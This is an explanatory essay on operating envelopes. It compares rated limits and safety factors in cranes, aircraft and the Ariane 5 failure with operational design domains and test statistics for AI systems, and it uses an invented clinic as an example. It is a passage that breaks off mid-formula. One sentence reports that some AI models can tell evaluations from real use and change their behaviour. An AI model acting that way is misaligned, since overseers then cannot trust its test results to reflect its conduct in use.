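# Operating envelopes for AI systems: why use beyond the tested scope is an engineering risk

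## Rated limits and safety margins in engineering, and how AI systems compare

An operating envelope is the set of conditions under which tests, analysis or experience have shown that a system works with acceptable safety. For a crane, those conditions include the weight on the hook, the reach of the boom and the slope of the ground. AI systems have envelopes too. A program that reads chest X-rays may have a good record on images from one hospital but none on images from another. A system may still work well outside its envelope, but nobody has shown that it does, and that lack of evidence is itself an engineering risk.

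The problem comes up whenever an organisation wants to use an AI system beyond what its developer tested, whether for a new kind of task, in a harsher setting, or for the same task with some of the protective measures switched off. Mechanical and aerospace engineers have dealt with such requests for most of a century. People working on AI have borrowed some of their vocabulary and some of their habits, and the habits apply to AI better than the engineers' calculations do.

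### How a machine gets its rated limit

A product's rated limit is the highest load, or the most severe condition, at which its maker permits use. To set one, engineers find out where the thing fails, either by calculation or by loading a specimen until it gives way. They then divide by a safety factor, a number greater than one:

rated limit = load at failure ÷ safety factor

The safety margin is the gap between the rated limit and the load that would cause failure. Engineers also record the conditions under which the rated limit holds, and fit protective devices that keep the load from exceeding it.

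Mobile cranes show how a rated limit is derived from a failure point. Where stability sets the limit, *Crawler locomotive and truck cranes*, a workplace regulation in the US Code of Federal Regulations, caps the rating at between 75 and 85 percent of the load that tips the crane in its least stable direction, depending on the mounting. For example, if a crawler crane without its stabilising arms tips at 20 tonnes at a certain reach, its rating at that reach can be at most 15 tonnes, a safety factor of about 1.33.

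That figure applies only under certain conditions. For cranes that run on rails, the track must be level to within 1 percent, the test load must hang still, and the hook and slings count as part of the load. Wind, soft ground and underinflated tyres all reduce the margin, and the regulation leaves the user to allow for them. It also requires a durable chart of the ratings in the cab where the operator can see it. Nobody may lift more than the rated load except in a test, where the limit is 110 percent of it. Raising the rating above the original requires approval from the manufacturer or final assembler. After a repair, the crane must stay idle until workers have put back the guards and reactivated the safety devices.

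The safety valve on a compressed-air tank is a simple example of a protective device. The eCFR's *Compressed Gas and Compressed Air Equipment* requires every tank to have safety valves that can release air fast enough to keep the pressure from rising more than 10 percent above the permitted maximum. No other valve may sit between the tank and its safety valve, since closing it would leave the tank unprotected while the safety valve still appeared to be in place. The argument that the tank is safe depends on both the tank and the valve, so it no longer holds if the valve is removed, even though the steel is as strong as before.

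A thin gas tank with a relief valve can be safer than a tank with thicker walls. Thicker walls make a tank less likely to burst, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. The textbook chapter *Safety* takes this example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

Aircraft structures have perhaps the best-known safety factor. US rules for airliners multiply the limit load, the greatest load designers expect in service, by 1.5 to get the ultimate load. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. The 2026 text of the eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards* still includes the factor-of-safety section, and the eCFR applies the same 1.5 factor to smaller aeroplanes.

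The safety factor of 1.5 used for aircraft came from experience rather than first principles. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, a NASA paper by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, traces it to US Air Corps requirements of 1930 and 1934, and to the observation that aeroplanes with roughly that much spare strength were already flying safely. The factor covers loads above the limit, bending beyond what the limit load produces, and parts that are thinner than the stress analysis assumed but still within tolerance. Loads above the limit do occur. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in a gust well beyond its design limit. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, at up to five times the force of gravity, and held together.

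The safety factor does not cover a mistaken stress analysis, a poor design, the natural variation in a metal's strength or a misdrilled hole. If spare strength saves a badly made part, that is luck. Zipay and colleagues also object to a habit that had spread through spacecraft work, where engineers treated designing a part to a factor of 2.0 as a reason not to test it. A large factor helps when the load is somewhat higher than expected, but it does little if engineers have misunderstood what the load is.

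Engineers can accept a smaller safety margin if they control operating conditions more tightly. When NASA adopted a lower safety factor of 1.4 for spacecraft, mainly to save weight, it compensated with launch-day software updates to limit loads during ascent, flight restrictions on re-entry, and instruments to check the structural models against flight data. An operator who dropped those controls but kept the lower factor would be flying a vehicle that nobody had judged acceptable.

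### Ariane 5 flight 501

Cranes, tanks and wings fail when something bends, bursts or falls over. Software has no such parts, but the loss of the first Ariane 5 shows that it also has an operating envelope.

Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket lifted off on 4 June 1996. Around 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, it swerved, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the conversion of a single number.

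Ariane 5 measured its orientation and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit with its own computer. The rocket carried two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Their design was almost the same as on Ariane 4, an older rocket still in service. Part of the software aligned the sensors before launch. Its results were useful only before lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. The team had used that feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common.

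The alignment function calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The code then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Any larger value caused an error. During the design, engineers had found seven variables at risk of this error and protected four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because the computer had a workload target of 80 percent and because they reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had "a large margin of safety".

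They were right about Ariane 4, whose early flight path kept the value below the limit with an adequate margin. Ariane 5 accelerated harder and flew a different path, and its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast.

At 36.7 seconds the value became too large for its format in the standby unit, and that unit's computer shut down. About a twentieth of a second later the active unit shut down for the same reason. The last thing the active unit sent was a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles to full deflection to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow, the boosters tore away from the main stage, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

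According to the Inquiry Board, both units were healthy when the software shut them down. The software had followed its specification, which required it to stop the processor after any error. That rule made sense for a random hardware fault, where a healthy spare can take over, but here the spare ran the same code and had shut down a moment earlier because of the same number.

The supplier had tested the unit in environmental conditions harsher than any that Ariane 5 was likely to produce. But nobody had tested it on Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification. In 1992 the project also decided to use software stand-ins instead of the real units in the full flight simulations, partly because the units were already considered qualified. The Board accepted the technical reasons for this but saw a definite risk in treating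 earlier use on Ariane 4 as validation. A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. The Board thought a written statement of the unit's operational restrictions would have exposed it too, and wanted to make such statements mandatory for every mission-critical device.

The engineers who left the conversion unprotected were relying on a real margin, but it depended on both the software and Ariane 4's trajectory. It no longer held when the project reused the software on a new rocket. The long record of success was good evidence about Ariane 4 flights, but it did not cover the one input that had changed.

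### The parts of a deployed AI system

An AI system in use is also assembled from several parts, and its safety record applies to that combination. The central part is the model, a large set of numbers that a developer has adjusted by training on data. Some models do one job, such as finding pedestrians in a camera image. Others, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, are general-purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, uses this term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

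A language model is surrounded by instructions, tools and safeguards. The instructions are standing text about its role and limits. The tools, such as a web browser, a database or a program that can send e-mail, each have certain permissions. Safeguards are any measures that prevent or limit harmful behaviour, including refusals that the developer has trained into the model, filters on inputs and outputs, limits on access, and monitoring. Engineers now often call the software around the model the harness. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it as the layer through which a language model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and produces effects outside itself.

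Developers and operators share control of all this. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) builds and supplies the model, and the operator (the "deployer") puts it to use. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model is an operator, and so is a bank that builds a customer assistant on another company's language model.

A safety evaluation tests how often, and under what provocation, an AI system does something harmful. Evaluators choose inputs or tasks, usually including deliberate attempts to draw out bad behaviour. They run the system on these, score the results against a criterion set in advance, and report a rate. The rate describes the tested configuration, which is the exact combination of model version, instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards used in the evaluation.

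Small changes to that combination can matter. *Trustworthy agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, attributes the behaviour of AI agents to four layers and warns that a poorly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can undermine a well-trained model. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* reports that seemingly trivial implementation details, even the length of a timeout, change the same model's scores on standard tests. These tests measure competence, and it would be surprising if the same details did not also affect rates of harmful behaviour, but showing that would take separate evidence.

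AI systems can also have a fault much like Ariane's. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) points out that a harness contains assumptions about what the model cannot do by itself, and that these become outdated as models improve. For example, an operator may have left an action unguarded because the old model could not carry it out. When the developer supplies a more capable model that can, that part of the code stays the same and the action is still unguarded.

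### Where the comparison with machines is weak

The comparison holds up well so far. Test evidence applies under particular conditions, safeguards are part of what the evaluators tested, and a component with a good record needs to be re-evaluated in a new setting. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives a medical example similar to Ariane. A developer trains an imaging system on data from a university hospital, and another hospital installs it for military veterans or rural patients. Cases that were rare in training become common, and error rates rise. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used in training or testing and those the model receives in use.

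A crane that can lift 15 tonnes can lift 10 under the same conditions, so one test near the top of the range also covers lighter loads. AI tasks have no comparable order of difficulty. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, experts on the international report found that AI systems perform unevenly, solving advanced problems but struggling with simpler ones. A good result on hard cases therefore does not show that a system will handle easy ones, and it is often unclear which cases are hard. Engineers can sometimes build a scale for one narrow condition, such as fog in front of a camera, but nobody has a convincing scale for the requests a customer might type.

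There is also no theory that predicts where an AI model will fail. In 2006 Airbus bent a full-size A380 wing until it broke, somewhere between 1.45 and 1.5 times the limit load. The wing missed its target by less than 3 percent, and in FlightGlobal's *Airbus A380 test wing breaks just below ultimate load target* the company's head of engineering took the result as proof that its computer model was accurate. Larsen and Raju's *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach* describes how structural engineers can also treat load and strength as distributions, with failure expected where the two overlap. Neither distribution is known for a trained AI model. Its data serve as its specification, as the National Academies explain, and no data set covers every possible input. Mathematical proofs of good behaviour exist only for narrow classes of disturbance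 and do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing.

Failure can also arrive abruptly. A steel beam usually sags more and more before it gives way, and an inspector can see it sagging. A model may label a stop sign correctly and then, after someone has put a few small stickers on it, label it as a speed limit. Researchers describe the property they would like as robustness, which *Safety* states as a formula:

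for all x and x′: if d(x, x′) < ε, then f(x) = f(x′)

Here f is the model, x and x′ are two inputs, d measures how different they are, and ε is a small distance. The condition says that inputs close together should get the same answer. No useful classifier satisfies this everywhere, because there are inputs just either side of any boundary where its answer changes. Machines can fail abruptly too. Brittle materials crack without warning, and a crane stays upright until it tips, but the crane's maker knows the load at which it will tip.

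A safety factor allows for loads, such as wind, that run somewhat higher than expected, but not for loads that someone has chosen because the structure cannot bear them. People who want an AI model to misbehave can try thousands of inputs and keep the one that works, so a low average failure rate offers little reassurance against them. On RobustBench, a standard test of image classifiers under attack, the National Academies put the best accuracy at not much more than 70 percent after years of work.

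A wing on a test rig bends as it would in the air, but some AI models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to the report's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP). When that happens, test results may not describe how the system behaves in use, even within the tested conditions.

AI is easier to test in some ways. Airbus could break that wing only once, but evaluators can run a model a million times without wearing it out, and every copy is the same. They can therefore gather a lot of evidence about the conditions they choose, but much less about other conditions, because they lack the physics a structural engineer would use to extrapolate. A crane operator who lifts 5 percent more than the rating breaks the rules but has a fair idea of how much margin is left. The operator of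 a language model who gives it a new tool or removes a filter usually has no comparable figure. The Inquiry Board's more modest demand still applies to AI, that whoever supplies a critical component should declare in writing the restrictions on its use.

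## Writing down the limits of an AI system

Engineers in automated driving already write down the kind of restrictions that the Ariane inquiry wanted. An operational design domain (ODD) lists the operating conditions for which they designed an automated system. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that aviation, shipping and the railways have since adapted the idea.

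### Operating conditions for a driving system

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. It defines an ODD as the conditions in which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", as quoted by Ryan and McDermid in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* These conditions include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

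The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sorts the entries into three groups. Scenery covers the fixed surroundings, such as lanes, junctions, signs and road surfaces. Environmental conditions cover weather, dust, lighting and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. An entry can include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only when another condition holds.

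ISO also wants the boundaries to be objective, so that a tester can tell which side of the line a situation falls on. Real permits don't always meet that standard. The California DMV (2023), the state's motor vehicle department, gave Mercedes-Benz a permit that allows its Drive Pilot system to operate only on highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. A tester could check those limits with almost nothing more than a clock and a speedometer. The permit also excludes heavy rain, which engineers could define in millimetres per hour. But it also excludes any weather "determined to impact performance" of the system, which is circular because nobody can apply that limit without already knowing which weather makes the system perform badly.

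The ODD for Waymo's driverless cars in California is much broader. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers every type of road the cars can reach for rides and deliveries, every speed limit, all hours of the day, and all rain and fog. The main restrictions are a map of the service area and a ban on driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the road. At certain times, in certain weather or around certain road features, Waymo may set narrower limits than the ones regulators approved.

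An ODD describes the conditions a system is designed for, so it matches the operating envelope, which rests on evidence, only if someone has tested the system throughout the ODD. California partly requires such testing. Under an order from the California DMV, makers of most autonomous vehicles must drive at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain" before they apply to deploy. The minimum doesn't grow with the size of the domain, so a maker with a narrow ODD has denser evidence than one whose ODD covers every road and almost all weather. Proposed rules from the California DMV (2025) would also have makers certify that their vehicles cannot drive themselves in areas outside the declared domain, which would make the geographic limit a built-in safeguard.

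ISO distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the target operational domain (the real conditions where someone plans to use the vehicle) and the current operational domain (the conditions around it now). ISO doesn't expect any written ODD to cover everything that occurs in the target domain. Developers therefore need to test inside the ODD, at its boundary, and beyond it, and the vehicle needs a safe way to respond when it leaves the ODD.

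Whoever writes an operating envelope also has to choose how to treat conditions that nobody listed. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, contrast restrictive definitions, which allow only the listed conditions, with permissive ones, which allow everything not explicitly excluded. Their own operational design domain is restrictive, and a computer can check it. In their example, lane width must lie between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and the software rejects any other value. A restrictive definition suits an envelope better, because a condition that nobody thought of stays outside the envelope until someone tests it.

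### The aviation version

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in 2024, uses the term "operational domain" for the whole system and "ODD" only for the AI component inside it. A car maker's ODD therefore corresponds to EASA's operational domain.

The AI component needs its own list of operating conditions because a description of the flight may leave out conditions that affect the model. A camera-based model, for example, depends on brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The component's ranges may be narrower than those of the whole system if the model performs well in only part of the domain. Occasionally they are wider, because training on a broader range can improve the model.

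EASA also allows ranges to depend on each other. For example, a landing aid might work at high speed in clear air and at low speed in mist, but not at high speed in mist. A table that gave only a maximum speed and a minimum visibility would wrongly allow that last case. EASA wants experts in both the aircraft system and the AI component to check the parameters, their ranges and the links between them.

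This guidance sets objectives but leaves the method to the applicant. Werner and colleagues fill part of the gap with a sequence of steps. Developers describe how people will use the system, tabulate its operating conditions, work out which functions the AI component performs, and only then write the component's ODD. The descriptions must include scenarios outside the system's operating conditions, to show how it behaves there.

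The rules are still developing. The 2024 guidance covers only models that stay frozen after approval. In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a consultation on a further issue of the guidance that adds more AI techniques and more autonomous systems. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) suggested questions for regulators to ask applicants, including "What should the system not be used for?"

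### Why a careful list can still be wrong

People write an ODD in terms they understand, such as fog, night and junctions. A trained model receives arrays of numbers, and its performance may change at boundaries that have no name in English. Ryan and McDermid, safety engineers at the University of York, argue that the domain people write down therefore differs from the one in which the model works. They show an image model that classed street art on a building as a bus, a case no ordinary ODD would include. Conversely, fog may be hard for a human driver but not for the model.

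They also cite the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The software kept reclassifying her and lost track of her path each time. Adding more entries to the list, or more data, would close some gaps of this kind, but they think it could also create false confidence. They propose probing the trained model to find its actual domain, then adding protection where the gaps are dangerous. This is a position paper, and they admit they don't know how feasible the probing would be, but their criticism of written domains doesn't depend on that.

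Another approach derives the list from recordings. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded situation as a point whose coordinates are measurements such as speed and altitude. Every recorded point i gives a new situation x a local score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines the N scores:

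α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded points each give a score of 0.5 and the rest give 0, the combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The situation counts as inside the domain if its combined score reaches a threshold. The team sets that threshold using held-back recordings, so that the method wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar situations. If the team also has examples known to lie outside the domain, it reduces the influence of nearby recorded points until those examples score below the threshold.

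The team tested this method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain it already knew. Over 99 percent of the sampled situations that the method accepted belonged to the domain. But with the threshold set to exclude at most 10 percent of situations like the recorded ones, the method accepted only 59 percent of the valid samples for one part and 46 percent for the other, because large areas of the domain were missing from the recordings.

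The method also worked well when the data had gaps. The team removed one region from the data and compared the method with the simplest alternative, a convex shape stretched around all the remaining points. The convex shape admitted 55 percent of the test points from the missing region, while the new method admitted about 4 percent. That fell to about 0.5 percent when the method was given examples from that region labeled as outside.

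Christensen and colleagues say clearly that their method finds where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. A dangerous situation that appears in the recordings stays inside the domain. The method also describes the data, not the model's behaviour, so it doesn't find the hidden boundaries that Ryan and McDermid worry about. It also needs conditions that people can express as numbers with a meaningful distance between them. Software can convert sentences into numbers too, but the distance between them may not reflect the difference in danger, since "take one tablet" and "take ten tablets" differ by only one word.

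### Extending the idea to general-purpose models

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed operational design domains (ODDs) for AI in general, including models that handle text and images for almost any purpose. Most audits examined a model's general properties without considering where people would use it. Khlaaf argued that nobody can assess the risk of a model by itself when it has so many possible uses, and therefore called for a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general.

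The proposed ODD has five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at risk. Assessors work through the combinations and record each hazard. In one sample entry, a skin cancer classifier misses a cancer on a skin tone that was poorly represented in its training data. The entry lists this hazard as critical in severity and probable in frequency.

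These categories help identify hazards, but they don't yet set limits. "Race", for example, is a reason to check results for different groups, but it doesn't define a range within which to keep the system. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of harm. More recent work on AI agents has come closer to limits that software could enforce. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) covers what a model running a computer network may observe, which tools it may call, which checks it must pass and how to stop unsafe actions. In *Agentic Problem Frames*, Park (2026) puts an agent's boundaries, working context and evaluation criteria into a formal job description, though support for this approach is so far conceptual.

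A usable envelope for a language model needs entries for at least nine dimensions, in addition to the exact model version.

The task should be narrow enough that two people would agree whether a request falls under it. For example, "draft replies to questions about repeat prescriptions" is narrow enough, unlike "help with patient communication". The stakes need their own entry because the same task can be harmless or dangerous. A bad summary of a staff meeting is a nuisance, but one of a drug chart could kill someone. A useful entry records the worst plausible result of an error and whether anyone could reverse it.

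The written limits need to specify the system's users, including the people who type, the people who rely on the output and the people it concerns, because a pharmacist may notice a wrong dose that a patient would follow. The limits also need to specify languages, as well as dialects and accents if the system takes speech. EASA gives accents as an example of the user diversity that test data should represent.

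The length of a conversation matters because a language model usually receives the earlier messages along with the latest one. The input at the fortieth message is therefore very different from the input at the first, and a test of single questions provides no evidence about how the model responds to it.

For tools, the entry should separate permission to read from permission to change or send something. It should also state the degree of autonomy, since two systems with the same e-mail tool differ greatly if only one waits for approval. EASA's levels offer a rough scale. At the lowest level, a person acts on the system's advice. At higher levels, the system acts while a person oversees it and can override it. At the top, the system acts with remote human supervision or none.

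The safeguards entry should list every filter, approval step and monitor that was running during the tests, with its settings, because the test results apply to the system with those protections in place.

Volume is easy to forget because it doesn't change any single answer. If one draft in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, a clinic that produces 200 drafts a day can expect one every 50 days, while a national service that produces 20,000 a day can expect two a day. Higher volume also makes checking harder, since someone who has to read 200 drafts an hour can't give each one as much attention as someone who has to read 20.

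### What the developer's documents add

Two documents from the model's developer help fill in these entries. A system card describes how the developer evaluated the model and what it found. A usage policy sets out which uses the developer forbids or allows only under certain conditions. The developer may also state an intended purpose, which can have legal consequences.

A system card is evidence about the model and the safeguards the developer tested with it. It can't cover an operator's own instructions, databases and reviewers, because the developer didn't have them. A usage policy deals mainly with task, users and stakes, so an operator will usually have to set its own limits on conversation length, volume and reviewer workload, and support them with its own tests.

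The two documents also differ in what an omission means. A usage policy works largely like a permissive ODD because it generally allows any use it doesn't prohibit, whereas a use missing from the system card is untested. An operator who finds no ban on a task is therefore generally permitted to try it, but the lack of a ban isn't evidence that the task is safe.

An envelope should record why each limit exists. Some limits exist because nobody has tested beyond them, and others because the system failed when tested beyond them. New tests can move the first kind, and an improved system may move the second. Even perfect test results don't remove an ethical limit. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can navigate a crowded hospital corridor, though hospital policy bars it from the corridor at certain hours.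 Commercial limits may have nothing to do with safety. If a developer caps the number of requests per minute to protect its computing capacity, a customer who pays for a higher cap has no new evidence about how the system performs at the higher volume.

A single limit can exist for several reasons. The boundary of Waymo's service area depends on both regulators' approval and testing, since the company validates its system in a new area before starting driverless operation there.

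### An invented example: replies to patients' messages

Suppose that a clinic uses a language model to draft replies to messages from its patients. The clinic, its tests and all the figures here are invented. Before launch, its staff tested one version of the model on past messages and then ran a supervised trial. They wrote down this envelope:

| Dimension | Limit | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
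| Task | Draft replies about appointments, repeat prescriptions and test results that a doctor has already explained | Staff tested nothing else |
| Users | Adult patients writing for themselves; trained nurses and doctors as reviewers | Staff tested no other groups |
| Languages | English and Spanish | Vietnamese drafts failed; other languages are untested |
| Conversation length | Up to six messages | Longest exchange in the tests |
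| Tools and permissions | Read the calendar and medication list; change nothing | Staff tested read access only |
| Autonomy | Draft only; a reviewer edits and sends | Every trial reply had a reviewer |
| Safeguards | Filter that sends urgent symptoms to a nurse; reviewer's approval; full log | All three ran throughout the trial |
| Stakes | No new symptoms or dose changes; no news of serious illness | The first two are untested; the third is an ethical decision |
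| Volume | 300 drafts a day; 25 per reviewer per hour | Highest load in the trial |

The clinic then receives four proposals. In the first, two newly trained nurses want to use the assistant for questions in Spanish about repeat prescriptions, which would raise the daily total from 220 drafts to 260. Every entry still holds, so this use is inside the envelope.

A manager suggests letting the assistant send appointment replies by itself overnight. The task was tested, but this use is outside the envelope on autonomy and safeguards. The trial measured how often errors reached patients after a nurse or doctor had corrected the drafts, but not how often they would reach patients without that correction.

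Helping a doctor word the news of a cancer diagnosis is also outside the operating envelope, but for a different reason. The clinic decided that a person should write such messages from the first word, and good test results wouldn't settle whether it should change that rule.

In the last proposal, Polish-speaking patients would write through a translation app, so their messages would reach the clinic in English. Read literally, the language entry allows this. But nobody recorded whether the test messages included machine translations, so the status of this use is undetermined. A mistranslated symptom could get past both the filter and the reviewer. The clinic should treat this use as outside the envelope for now, look through the test messages, and run new tests if it finds no translated ones. It should also rewrite the entry to specify the language the patient writes in.

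### Can a general-purpose model have an envelope?

People can ask a general-purpose model for anything, so one objection is that it has no definable envelope. Khlaaf's answer is to assess each application separately, and the clinic shows how that can work. Its staff need to know how one version handles a few kinds of message in two languages, with a nurse reading every draft, not whether the model writes good poetry or sound contracts.

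A clinic controls what it asks its AI assistant to do, but not what patients write. Someone who asks about an appointment may mention chest pain in the last line, which puts the input outside the envelope even though the clinic has changed nothing. Written limits therefore need to be paired with a way to detect such inputs during use.

There are also too many combinations to test. Even with only five settings for each of the nine dimensions, there are 5⁹, or nearly two million. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes five dimensions of its own for AI agents and treats them as separately certifiable, even though they may interact. EASA's linked ranges are safer, because an assistant might do well in long English conversations and short Spanish ones but badly in long Spanish ones.

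An operating envelope is hardest to define for a public chatbot, because the deployment is nearly as general as the model. The developer can still set the chatbot's tools, permissions and safeguards, and test the most common and most dangerous uses. But the envelope's entries for task, users and stakes would have to be so broad that no realistic set of tests could support them.

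## What a test result shows, inside and outside the tested scope

Suppose the invented clinic runs 3,000 test messages through its drafting assistant, and its doctors find no dangerous errors in the replies. That is a good result, but it doesn't show that the error rate is zero, and it applies only to messages like the ones in the test.

### How low a failure rate a clean result supports

Let p be the true probability that the assistant fails on one message. If the tests are independent, the probability that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p so high that a clean result would occur less than 5 percent of the time, so the limit is where

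(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the clinic can use the rule of three to say with 95 percent confidence that the assistant's failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. An assistant with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 tests less than about one time in 20.

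Very low rates take a lot of tests. To support a limit of one failure in a million, the clinic would need three million clean results. It would also need some luck, because even a good system doesn't always have a clean run. If the true rate were 0.05 percent, half the permitted 0.1 percent, the assistant would pass all 3,000 tests only 22 percent of the time. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for planning a test that tolerates some failures:

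n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² ÷ (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and p is the rate the tester expects. The values z₁ and z₂ set the risks of rejecting a good system and of accepting a bad one. Both equal 1.645 if the tester allows a 5 percent risk of each error. If p₀ is 0.1 percent and p is 0.05 percent, the clinic would need about 31,500 tests.

All these figures assume that each test adds new information. If the clinic wrote 30 messages and reworded each of them 100 times, its 3,000 tests might provide little more information than 30 tests, which support a limit of only about 10 percent. The figures also assume that the doctors notice every failure. If they miss half, the limit from 3,000 tests with no reported failures doubles to 0.2 percent.

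### Why the mix of inputs matters

A frozen image classifier gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, so it may seem odd to speak of its probability of failure. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that the probability comes from the inputs:

failure rate = sum over all inputs x of fail(x) × P(x)

In this sum, fail(x) is 1 if the model gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and P(x) is how often x occurs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so for them fail(x) is the probability of getting x wrong. Either way, the same model's failure rate depends on P(x).

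Wiesbrock illustrates this with a program that tells cats from dogs in photographs. It recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94 percent. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 percent. Both measurements are correct, but in Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio at about four cats to three dogs, the program would be right 90.7 percent of the time. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the results for each animal by how common it is there.

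Wiesbrock proposes adding probabilities to a complicated system's operational design domain (ODD) to make such weighting possible. For a driverless train, the extended ODD estimates how often each kind of weather, track and signal occurs, and how conditions affect each other, such as there being fewer pedestrians on rainy days. Engineers enter the frequency of each condition and describe the dependencies as functions, and software calculates the probability of every combination. Engineers can then draw test cases in those proportions, or reweight the results of tests they have already run.

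The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the estimated frequencies. The method also works best if the failure rate is the same throughout each category, and Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly divide the conditions that finely. But in earlier experiments, even rough frequencies gave better results than covering the combinations regardless of how common they were. The approach would be harder to apply to a language model, because free-text requests have no obvious set of categories.

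Even a correctly weighted average can hide a serious problem. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train may miss at most one in 100 million people on the track. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin but two in 100 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million and the train passes the test, although it is 200 times as likely to miss someone with dark skin. If a limit must hold for every group, testers need enough cases from each group to check it.

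### When live use goes beyond the tests

Reweighting can't help with conditions that the tests left out altogether. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 95 percent of the clinic's live messages resemble the test messages and the other 5 percent are of a new kind. The overall failure rate is then

0.95 × (rate on familiar messages) + 0.05 × (rate on new messages)

If the assistant fails on 0.1 percent of the familiar messages and 10 percent of the new ones, the overall failure rate is 0.095 + 0.5, or about 0.6 percent. That is about six times the limit the tests seemed to support, and most of the failures come from the new messages, which make up one in 20.

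If the clinic knows nothing about the new messages, it can't rule out that the assistant fails on all of them. The overall limit then rises to 0.095 + 5, or about 5.1 percent. Another 27,000 clean tests on familiar messages would lower it only to 5.0 percent, but 300 clean tests on the new kind would lower the limit for those messages to 1 percent and the overall limit to about 0.15 percent. Confidence in that overall limit is at least 90 percent instead of 95, because either of the two limits behind it could be wrong.

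Sometimes live use contains the same inputs as the tests but in different proportions. Suppose that no input is more than c times as frequent in live use as it was in testing. Each term in Pai's sum can then grow by a factor of at most c, so

live failure rate ≤ c × test failure rate

For example, if Spanish messages made up 2 percent of the clinic's tests but make up 10 percent of live use, and nothing else has changed, c is 5 and the limit rises from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent.

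This limit is safe but often well above the real failure rate, because it covers the case where every failure falls on the inputs that became more common. The tester who used mostly dogs measured a failure rate of 14 percent. Cats are 5.7 times as common in Wiesbrock's Germany as in that test, so the formula gives a limit of 80 percent on the live failure rate, which is really 9.3 percent. If an input occurs in live use but had no chance of appearing in the tests, no value of c is large enough, and the test results set no limit on failures for that input.

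A well-known result from learning theory tries to say more about new conditions. Ben-David and colleagues, in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), consider models that choose between two answers, and prove that

live error ≤ test error + D + λ

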